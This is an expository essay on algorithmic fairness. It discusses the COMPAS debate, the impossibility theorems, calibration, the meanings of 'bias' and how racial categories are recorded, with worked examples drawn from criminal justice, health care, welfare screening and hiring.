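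She added that rearrest records include only people the police caught. According to the FBI figures she cited, American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. The identity holds for the recorded numbers even when they are wrong.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for scores at about the same time. Their first condition is calibration within each group. The other two adapt equalised odds to scores, requiring that the average score be the same in both groups among people with Y=1, and also among people with Y=0. A risk score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

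The conflict follows from simple algebra. When a score is calibrated in a group, the group's average score equals its base rate p. Call the average score of people with the outcome x and the average score of everyone else y. Then px + (1−p)y = p, so y = p/(1−p) × (1−x). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, y would have to equal both 1.5 × (1−x) and about 0.43 × (1−x). This is possible only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

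Human behaviour cannot be predicted perfectly, so in practice the exception that matters is equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a lender can always meet the three conditions by giving every applicant the same score, the shared base rate, but that score is useless for deciding who gets a loan. A more informative score may or may not meet the conditions.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a related reason. If a share p of a group repays, the group's approval rate is p times the approval rate of its repayers plus (1−p) times the approval rate of its defaulters. Equalised odds requires those two rates to be the same in both groups. When p differs between the groups, their overall approval rates can then match only if the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which makes its decisions no better than random at telling them apart.

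The proofs don't depend on the use of software, so they apply equally to a judge or a loan officer going by instinct. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that almost any assignment of risk scores is open to some natural complaint of bias, but they declined to recommend which complaint to take most seriously.

### How much a small tolerance changes

The theorems are about exact equality, which no auditor demands. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect. They showed that the permitted departure from equal base rates or perfect prediction shrinks to zero as the tolerance for violating the conditions does. This does not establish how large that departure can be at the tolerances people use.

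Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, measured how much room there is to satisfy the criteria approximately. They began with overall accuracy in place of PPV, because the algebra is easier. Suppose the two groups may differ by up to γ in false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy, and their base rates differ by d. The share of possible combinations of error rates that satisfies these limits is then 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 1 − 0.25, or three quarters. Many of those combinations describe systems nobody would want, so the figure reflects how loose the limits are more than how many good models are available.

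There was no simple formula for PPV, so the team used a computer to count solutions on a grid. It found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, solutions were plentiful as long as base rates differed by less than about 20 points, and they were most common when both base rates were near 50 per cent.

The researchers then examined five real datasets, covering Ukrainian and Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and the American census survey. For each outcome and each way of grouping people, they asked whether they could select a certain share of people and keep all three measures close across groups without making the selection less precise. At least one size of selection worked in 29 of 32 cases. In data on American commuting times, base rates for racial groups differed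 by as much as 20.6 points, yet solutions existed for selections of 5 to 55 per cent of people. For a Ukrainian German-language exam, the base rates for rural and urban pupils differed by less, 18.4 points, but there was no solution. Those rates were about 27 and 9 per cent, much further from 50 per cent than the rates in the commuting data.

These results show that a suitable selection exists, but Bell and colleagues found the selections using the actual outcomes, which a real system has to predict. They say the next problem is how to train such a model. Dividing people more finely, for example by race and sex together, also tends to widen the differences in base rates and leaves fewer solutions.

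Still, the finding changes how one should read the COMPAS dispute. With base rates 12 points apart, the theorems do not require error-rate gaps as large as the roughly 20 points ProPublica reported, though some people used them to excuse those gaps. Suppose the White figures stayed the same and a stricter threshold for Black defendants flagged 47.5 per cent of those who were later rearrested and 28.4 per cent of those who were not. PPV for Black defendants would then be 63.9 per cent, and all three measures would be within 5 points of the White figures. However, this would mean openly using race to set the threshold and missing more than half of the Black defendants who were rearrested, where COMPAS missed 28 per cent. A court might well reject such a threshold for those reasons, but that would be a decision that someone could be asked to defend.

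### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Much of the later debate has been about whether ProPublica measured the right thing. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that error rates are a poor guide to discrimination because they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the decision maker behaves.

In a made-up example, a court knows everyone's exact chance of reoffending and flags those above 50 per cent. One group has 100 people with a 60 per cent chance and 100 with a 20 per cent chance. The court flags the first hundred, of whom 40 will not reoffend. In total, 120 people in the group will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 33 per cent. A second group has 50 people with a 60 per cent chance and 150 with a 20 per cent chance. The court flags 20 of the 140 people in that group who will not reoffend, a false positive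 rate of 14 per cent. The first group's rate is more than double the second's, even though the court treats people with the same risk the same way.

Economists and lawyers who look for discrimination usually compare people at the margin, checking whether the least risky person flagged in one group is as risky as the least risky person flagged in the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel call error rates infra-marginal because these rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. In an abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel recommends treating people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. He considers calibration desirable but little guarantee that decisions are equitable.

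The weak point in this position is the phrase "similar risk". Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves note that the choice of features and outcome determines the spread of risk. If a lender collects detailed information about one group and hardly any about another, the second group's estimates will bunch around its average, and a single threshold will treat its creditworthy members badly. This could not happen in the court example, because the court knew everyone's true risk. With real data, a gap in error rates might come from differences in the groups' circumstances or from the lender collecting too little information about one group, and an auditor cannot tell which from the rates alone.

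### Coins, rooms and people

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden uses a thought experiment to argue against error rates as criteria of fairness. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each label as the score and predicts heads when that number is above 0.5. Hedden takes it to be obvious that this algorithm is perfectly fair. It ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

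In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
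| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates every criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. The impossibility theorems do not explain these violations, because the base rates are equal. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden allows that a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong. He also thinks that when an algorithm's use has unjust results, the best remedy may be to change something other than the algorithm, such as the criminal justice system or how people act on the score.

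Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example is fair because each coin's label describes that particular coin, which anyone could check by tossing it a thousand times. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times and count the arrests, so a system like COMPAS estimates a person's probability from what other, similar people did. On their view this difference matters morally, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, and judging them by the conduct of others goes against that claim unless something justifies it. A fair distribution of the resulting mistakes might be part of the justification. Equalised odds could then be required for predictions about people even though it is not required for coins.

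This objection is logically right, since one exception refutes a rule for all predictions but leaves a narrower rule standing. But Hedden had anticipated part of it. He asks readers to imagine randomly sorting people into two rooms after any calibrated algorithm has scored them on real behaviour, such as loan defaults. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but it is hard to believe that anyone has been wronged because of the room they were sent to. If using other people's data were enough to make unequal error rates unfair, they should be unfair here too. The room assignments seem to give people no reason to care about the groups, whereas race does because of its history. Neither the coin example nor the distinction between kinds of data accounts for that history.

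### What calibration says about one person

Calibration is the only criterion that passes Hedden's test. The usual case for it is that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes this because people belong to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for some of those groups will be miscalibrated for others.

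Hu's example is Emily, a White 20-year-old woman with a risk score of 8. Among people who score 8, the outcome occurs in 80 per cent of each racial group, Black and White, and 80 per cent of each age group, 20 and 35, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the outcome occurs in 92.5 per cent of the men with that score, 67.5 per cent of the women, and 70 per cent of the White women aged 20. Emily's chance could be 80, 67.5 or 70 per cent, depending on which of these groups one uses to estimate it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn and has no generally accepted solution.

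COMPAS was a similar case. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. So although Northpointe could defend the "high" label as meaning roughly the same for Black and White defendants, it meant quite different things for men and women.

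Calibrating a score for more groups helps but doesn't solve the problem. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every possible group, because for any other predictor, someone could define a group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. If a court knew the right group for each defendant, it could look up the right probability directly and wouldn't need calibration as a reason to trust the score.

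A defender of calibration can fall back on the weaker claim, which Hu anticipates, that an 8 means the same on average for White people as for Black people, whatever it means for Emily. This position is respectable, but it gives up most of what made calibration look special. Calibration was supposed to tell a judge what to believe about the individual defendant, whereas error rates only described averages. If calibration describes averages too, people need some other argument for preferring it. Hu's argument does not show that a badly miscalibrated score is harmless. A court would have good reason to worry if it learned that its 8s meant 90 per cent for one race and 50 per cent for another.

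### How institutions choose, and what happened in Amsterdam

Practitioners tend to pick one metric and a cut-off, as Ferrara observes. It is more defensible to choose by asking what the decision does to people. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school deciding which pupils to tutor. The serious mistake there is to pass over a child who needs help, so the school should compare false negative rates. False positives matter more when the decision is a punishment or an investigation, because the serious mistake is then to target someone who did nothing. Chouldechova, considering penalties, thought it might sometimes be best to give up equal PPV, because equalising one error rate while the other diverges between groups just moves the harm from one set of people to another.

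Amsterdam chose between the criteria more conscientiously than most. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look for error or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described its development in a joint investigation in 2025. The city decided that the burden of wrongful investigation should fall evenly across groups, which meant comparing false positives. The developers left nationality and gender out of the inputs, but their first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. They corrected this by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

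The correction worked in tests on old records. But when the city tried the system on live applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city dropped the system for both reasons.

Amsterdam's attempt failed because a balance achieved on past applicants did not carry over to new ones, and because a correction aimed at one grouping did nothing to protect another. The impossibility theorems do not explain the failure, since the city had chosen one criterion and was not trying to satisfy several. The episode supports using fairness metrics at least as strongly as it suggests they are fragile, because nobody would have known about the failure without the city's measurements by group.

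### The groups that every side accepted

ProPublica took each defendant's race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classified people as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, and 343 of them as "Other". Northpointe's defence also compared Black and White defendants. Chouldechova kept only the people recorded as Black or White, about 85 per cent of the total. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each person is already labelled as a member of group 1 or group 2. Even Hu, who denies that any single grouping has a special claim to determine what a score means, starts from a table in which Emily's race, age and sex are already settled.

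Hedden comes closest to raising the question. He points out that rooms are not socially constructed and have no history of oppression, whereas race and gender are at least partly constructed and influence people's behavior and features. He then reasonably sets this difference aside, because a counterexample to a general rule need not be realistic.

None of the answers to the COMPAS dispute requires asking how risk scores shape social categories. Suppose that years of risk scores, and the detention that follows from them, have helped determine what being Black means in Broward County, including how employers, landlords and police treat people recorded as Black. Some of this effect might show up in the base rates. But the base rate, p, would still enter the equation as a fact about the group, and a score that met every criterion to within five points could still have the same effect.

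## Bias as departure from a standard

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was biased because they judged it by different standards. "Bias" has several established meanings, and the complaint that fairness criteria assume a neutral point of view applies much better to some of these meanings than to others.

### What people mean by "bias"

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value over many samples and the true value, or E[θ̂] − θ. An estimator that is biased in this sense can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose 70 per cent of borrowers in a small town repay, and a lender estimates that rate from ten past loans. The share of the ten who repaid is an unbiased estimate, but it typically misses by about 14 percentage points. If the lender instead takes the midpoint between that share and a national rate of 80 per cent,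 the estimate averages 75 per cent, a bias of 5 points. Its typical error falls to about 9 points, because random variation in the sample now has half the effect.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" for departure from any standard, whether statistical, moral or legal. In their example, women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures depart from women's share of the population. Whether either departure is a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on how the gap arose. Standards can also conflict. If race helps to predict repayment but the law forbids its use, a developer can meet the legal standard only by departing from the statistical one. Danks and London conclude that an accusation of bias is uninformative until the accuser names the standard.

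Friedman and Nissenbaum, who classified bias by its source in 1996, made unfairness part of the definition. *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) quotes their definition, under which a biased computer system tends to "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. This excludes random errors and systematic differences that are fair. Danks and London can call a bias harmless or even desirable, which would be a contradiction in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

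### The baseline in each criterion

A fairness metric measures how far a system's decisions depart from a baseline. For demographic parity, the baseline is equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. An auditor can adopt this baseline without believing that equal rates are natural or would appear if prejudice vanished.

The baseline for equalised odds and calibration comes from the recorded outcome Y. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a system can satisfy either criterion while preserving a bias already in Y.

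The problem can remain even when every recorded outcome is accurate. Suppose employers discriminate against disabled people, some of whom then lose their income and default on a loan. The lender's record of the default is correct. But equal opportunity, the weaker version of equalised odds, compares only people who repaid, so it leaves out everyone whom discrimination pushed into default. An auditor who uses demographic parity would still count them, but would also count a gap as unfair if it came from a real difference in need.

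### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much depends on the outcome column. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Many choose these patients using commercial risk scores of a kind that, by industry estimates, is applied to about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

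The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year. The hospital wanted to find people with the greatest health needs, and cost was a plausible stand-in because sicker patients generally receive more care. Obermeyer and colleagues could test how well cost represented health needs because they had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White.

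The score was close to calibrated by race for cost, but badly miscalibrated for health. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

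Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts these costs accurately will understate how ill Black patients are.

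An auditor using demographic parity would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged White patients. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those whom the algorithm selected automatically, which works out at roughly 4.5 per cent of Black patients and 2.8 per cent of White patients. An auditor who closed that gap would have taken places from Black patients, although they were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients.

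The auditor's choice of outcome mattered more than the choice between calibration and equalised odds. The algorithm would have passed a calibration check with cost as Y and failed one with health as Y. The study does not report error rates, but equalised odds would probably have depended on the outcome in the same way. Black patients cost slightly more overall, so with "high cost" as the outcome, any gap in error rates would probably have seemed to favour them. With "very ill" as the outcome, the test should have exposed the problem, because equally ill Black patients had lower bills and therefore tended to get lower scores.

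The study's best-known figure, the rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers kept replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. People often misread the figure. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for instance, describes it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The researchers also trained new models on different targets. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled the share, but left it far below 46.5 per cent. The simulation had an advantage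 over the models because it used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which a model has to predict.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Working with the researchers, it then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84 per cent. The improvement came from choosing a better measure, and it required no change to the racial categories and no new fairness criterion. But a count of chronic conditions is imperfect, since it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

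### The complaint about neutrality

Critics argue that no system makes neutral judgements, because people decide what it should predict, who labels the examples, and which mistakes matter. Removing one of these influences leaves the others in place. In the critics' view, the terms "biased" and "debiasing" therefore wrongly suggest that an unbiased system is available.

Ghosh and Wilson support this view with a review of 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years at four leading venues. They found that 155 gave no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 gave only examples, such as a translation program that treats a doctor as male by default, and 94 measured or defined bias purely mathematically. Most of the 189 papers proposed a new debiasing method or a new benchmark. Ghosh and Wilson argue that this work pursues an objectivity that nobody can reach and treats all bias as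 bad. As a counterexample, they imagine a model that favours older adults and young children when offering flu vaccines, which most people would want it to do.

The figure of 155 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula sets a standard even when the researchers who use it never defend that standard. For example, the review quotes a 2024 definition by Ghate and two colleagues, who measured gender bias in image retrieval as the difference between the numbers of images showing each gender. Their baseline is an equal split, though a search for nurses should arguably match the profession's actual make-up. Failing to explain that choice is a fault, but it does not show that anyone believed in a neutral viewpoint. The review also drew heavily on language technology, so it offers little evidence about work on lending or criminal justice, where researchers such as Hardt and Chouldechova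 state exactly what they are comparing.

Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) found a similar gap in a smaller sample in *Moving beyond harm. A critical review of how NLP research approaches discrimination*. Only 22 of the 50 papers they read from 2022 on discriminatory language technology tried to explain why the behaviour being studied was wrong. They think "bias" cannot supply that explanation by itself, and they would rather make injustice the central idea.

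A related complaint is that the word "bias" obscures who holds power. Ghosh and Wilson quote Miceli, Posada and Yang, who wrote in 2022 that "data never represents an absolute truth" and that it comes out of unequal social relations. On this view, biases in a dataset often reflect the opinions of people privileged enough to create or label it. The health-care case fits this pattern fairly well. Companies and health systems chose cost as the target, and the patients who lost places had no obvious way to object. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the objective. They call it "bias laundering" when a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval.

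Wood and Edenberg (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, acknowledge that separating the senses of "bias" helps people to recognise and address clear harms, but they warn that it can also deflect accountability from those who build and deploy the systems. For example, the maker of the health-care algorithm could have truthfully said that its product was an unbiased predictor of cost. The company did not use that defence, but another might.

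### Standards that do not claim to be neutral

Danks and London would accept much of this. They deny that neutrality is always a sensible goal, and they point out that when standards conflict, no algorithm can be unbiased by all of them. They also show how a developer can make a moral standard explicit. An algorithm that allocates health care will affect the future population, so reproducing today's distribution of care may be wrong. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that show the distribution they want. The algorithm then departs from the statistical facts but comes closer to a moral standard that its developers can openly acknowledge.

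The developers have imposed their own values, as a critic may object, but they have also stated those values, which lets other people dispute them. The critics rely on standards too. Ghosh and Wilson ask researchers to consider whether an outcome is inequitable before calling it bad, and equity is a moral standard.

A comparison is often enough to measure bias, though the complaint also assumes that a point of zero bias is needed. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. This main finding doesn't depend on knowing what a perfect algorithm would have done, although they do mention an "unobserved optimal prediction" when they define the bias that comes from choosing the wrong target.

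*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment run from Monash University, similarly compares two evaluators, a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters. The researchers advertised real technology jobs in the United States, and both evaluators assessed the same recorded interviews with 1,019 applicants, using the same scoring criteria. The tool used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The underrepresented minorities in the study are mostly Black and Hispanic applicants.

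| | All assessed applicants | Recruiters' top quarter | AI tool's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

Replacing the recruiters with the tool would have changed who was shortlisted, but nobody knows what a neutral shortlist would have looked like. Which of the two was biased depends on the standard. By demographic parity, the tool was further from equality than the recruiters. It shortlisted men at about 64 per cent of the rate for women, which would fall short of the four-fifths rule. The recruiters shortlisted women at about 85 per cent of the rate for men, which would satisfy it.

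Avery and colleagues also used a different standard, success in the labour market, which they measured by looking up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. With both scores in the same model, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9 points. The AI tool was better by this standard, though its score explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job or role.

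Like health-care cost, later success in finding work is not a neutral standard. It depends on other employers' decisions, which an evaluator who shared their prejudices might predict rather well. The finding gives an employer a reason to prefer the tool only if the employer accepts such success as a fair sign of an applicant's quality.

Another test in the study avoids this difficulty. The recruiters received interviews in random order, yet their scores were low in the late morning, higher around midday and higher again in the evening. The AI scores for the same interviews showed almost no such pattern. One can call the recruiters biased without knowing what score any interview deserved, because the hour at which a recruiter hears an answer should not affect its score. This standard includes a judgement about what is relevant, but hardly anyone would dispute that judgement.

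### Where the complaint succeeds

The complaint about neutrality is sound when someone calls a system unbiased, or promises to debias it, without saying by what standard. It is also sound when an auditor treats Y as the truth just because it is in the database. Equalised odds and calibration make that mistake easy because neither formula takes into account where Y came from, so the health-care algorithm could have passed calibration audits for years.

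This objection has little force against the statistical sense of bias. An estimator has a stated target, and people may object to that target, but they cannot reasonably call the estimate's average distance from it a pretence of neutrality. The objection also does not weaken a comparison such as the one between equally scored Black and White patients. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition avoids it too, because the word "unfairly" is openly moral. Their definition still needs an account of unfairness, which a mathematical criterion can express but cannot justify.

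Measuring bias against a named standard still depends on how someone has defined the groups. Avery and colleagues grouped White and Asian applicants together because both are well represented in the technology industry, and they excluded from the analysis 27 people who identified as neither male nor female. In an industry with a different workforce, the same definition of an underrepresented minority would have covered different people.

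## How people are assigned to groups in the data

In the formulas for the fairness criteria, A stands for a column in the data that records each person's group. The entry for a borrower or defendant may be the person's own answer, an officer's impression, a copy from an older file, or a program's estimate based on a surname. These methods can produce different entries for the same person without anyone making a mistake, because they measure different things.

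### Where the labels come from

Even when people report their own group, they can choose only from the options on the form, and researchers often recode their answers. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) used the records of 129,633 hospital patients at Stanford. It counted patients as Hispanic if the hospital had recorded their ethnicity that way and used the recorded race for everyone else, so a patient recorded as both Black and Hispanic was not counted as Black. It also kept a small group of patients whose race was unknown. These patients died in hospital at an elevated rate, so deleting incomplete records would have removed some of the patients at greatest risk.

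An observer may assign the label without asking the person. Interviewers did this for the US census until 1960, when the Census Bureau began asking people to identify their own race. Hanna, Denton and colleagues report in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that police forces have no common practice. Some ask the person, some copy state records, and some rely on an officer's judgement. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told them that a person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

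Official records often don't show how people were assigned to groups. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters who investigated COMPAS, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how Broward County had classified defendants by race. Researchers can also end up mixing methods. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses a survey in which people stated their own race and a database of court records where the origin of the race labels is unclear. The database's creator had estimated which defendants were of Hispanic descent.

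Auditors who have no label at all can infer one. A common American method combines surname and address, using the formula

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that a neighbourhood contains 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 White Americans. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black are 0.5 × 3 to 0.5 × 1, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Programs can also estimate race from a photograph, but that estimate is based only on the person's appearance.

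### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Random errors in recording people's groups mix the groups together and make them look more alike. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from Greens and 1,000 from Blues, and approves 600 Greens and 500 Blues, a gap of 10 percentage points. If a clerk mislabels a random tenth of each group, the people labelled Green are 900 Greens and 100 Blues. The lender has approved 590 of the people labelled Green and 510 of those labelled Blue, so the measured gap is 8 points.

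Labelling errors that are related to the decision can widen the measured gap. Suppose the auditor infers the labels from addresses and labels every Green correctly, but mistakes 100 Blues in prosperous districts for Greens. The lender approved 80 of these 100. The auditor then finds 680 approvals among 1,100 supposed Greens, or 61.8 per cent, and 420 among 900 supposed Blues, or 46.7 per cent, a gap of 15 points.

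Random mislabelling cannot explain why COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants so much more often than White ones, because it would have made the gap look smaller. Errors could have exaggerated the gap only if they were related to the scores or arrests. Statisticians have worked on correcting for unreliable group labels, the subject of *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024). Any such correction requires some information about how the errors arise, which nobody has for the Broward County labels.

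### Several things called race

A label can be called wrong only if there is a right answer to compare it with, and one person's labels can differ without any of them being a mistake. Suppose a woman whose parents came from the Dominican Republic thinks of herself as Dominican and ticks "Hispanic" on a job application. A police officer records her as Black, and she assumes that most strangers see her that way too. A program that reads her surname labels her Hispanic.

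Hanna and colleagues describe such cases with a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who treats race as having several dimensions. The table lists the main dimensions and gives examples of what each may be suited to studying.

| Dimension | Usual measurement | Suited to studying |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity: how people see themselves | Open-ended question | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification: the box people tick | Form with fixed options | Population change, rates of illness |
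| Observed race: what others take someone to be | Interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race: what people believe others take them to be | Question about how most people see them | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype: racial appearance | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, provision of health care |

Observed race also depends on what information the observer has. A shop guard sees only a customer's appearance, while a landlord on the telephone hears an accent and a name. Hanna and colleagues warn that a researcher who picks the wrong dimension of race may misjudge the size of a disparity or miss part of it. In the health-care study, for example, the patients had identified themselves as Black or White. That suits an explanation based on patients' distrust of the health system better than one based on how doctors treat them, because doctors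 respond to the race they perceive.

### Concepts and measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social sciences' distinction between a construct and its measurement. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Income is one way to measure it. Measuring a construct requires assumptions, which Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state and test before using the results.

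Researchers test a measurement for reliability and validity. A reliable measurement gives similar results when someone repeats it, and the Wisconsin records fail that test. A valid measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. A program that infers race from surnames is reliable because the same name always produces the same answer, but its answers may still often differ from how people see themselves.

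*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises several kinds of validity from Jacobs and Wallach's account, and an auditor could use them to check a race variable. If the auditor wants to know whether landlords discriminate, the construct is the race that landlords perceive. Content validity requires the measurement to cover everything relevant, so rating skin colour from photographs would fall short if landlords also respond to accents. Convergent validity requires it to correlate with other measurements of the same construct, such as a second observer's judgements. Predictive validity requires it to predict related observable facts, perhaps how often strangers address someone in Spanish.

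Whether a race variable is valid depends on what it is used for. If an employer sees only a CV, a label inferred from the applicant's name may capture the employer's perception better than the applicant's self-reported race. The same label would be a bad choice for studying how people vote.

### How fairness researchers chose their categories

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined how the field had handled these choices. They started with every paper published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, the field's main specialist conference, and kept the 65 whose abstracts used words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" and whose text discussed race. They then removed five extended abstracts because these gave researchers little room to explain themselves. Abdu read the remaining 60 papers line by line and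 coded how each one defined race and the values behind the definition.

Few of the papers explicitly described how they had turned race into a variable, and fewer still justified it. Notions of race varied between papers and sometimes within a single analysis. A researcher might, for instance, introduce race as a legally protected status but then measure it by appearance. Many papers used categories that echoed American law, as earlier critics had noticed, but Abdu and colleagues found that the values of academic computer science were equally important. Earlier studies of those values describe a preference for general methods over methods fitted to one setting. That preference makes it natural to write "group 1" and "group 2" and leave the choice of groups to whoever applies the method.

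One person selected and coded the papers, which came only from the conference's first three years, and Abdu and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold beyond this sample. A missing justification also matters less in a paper that proves a theorem about any two groups than in one that reports a disparity between real people.

They also conclude, more boldly, that the fairness community is becoming a "race-making institution" and taking over decisions that legislatures and census offices used to make. A content analysis alone cannot establish that, because a category in a conference paper affects few people until a company or regulator adopts it.

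### Broad groups and narrow ones

American hospitals often record both Chinese and Indian patients as Asian. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested whether such broad categories hide differences in how well risk scores work. They used about 418,000 emergency department visits to check five risk scores across 26 narrower groups, for three medical outcomes and four performance measures. Within the same broad group, the scores worked significantly better for some narrower groups than for others, and these differences were often larger than those between the broad groups. The narrower groups differed in how often the outcomes occurred, in their typical medical measurements, and in how those measurements related to the outcomes. An audit that compared only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients could have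 missed much of this variation.

For example, suppose that 200 of the lender's 1,000 Green applicants belong to a smaller community, the Teals, and that the lender approved 80 of the Teals, 520 of the other 800 Greens and, as before, 500 of the 1,000 Blues. The table compares three ways of grouping the same 2,000 decisions.

| Grouping | Approval rates | Lowest rate divided by highest |
|---|---|---|
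| Teals counted as Greens | Greens 60%, Blues 50% | 0.83 |
| Teals counted separately | Greens 65%, Teals 40%, Blues 50% | 0.62 |
| Teals counted as Blues | Greens 65%, Blues 48.3% | 0.74 |

The lender would satisfy the four-fifths rule if the Teals were counted as Greens, but would fail it under either of the other groupings. Separating the Teals even changes the result for the Blues. The lender treated every Blue the same as before, but their ratio to the Greens falls from 0.83 to 0.77 because they are now compared with a more successful group.

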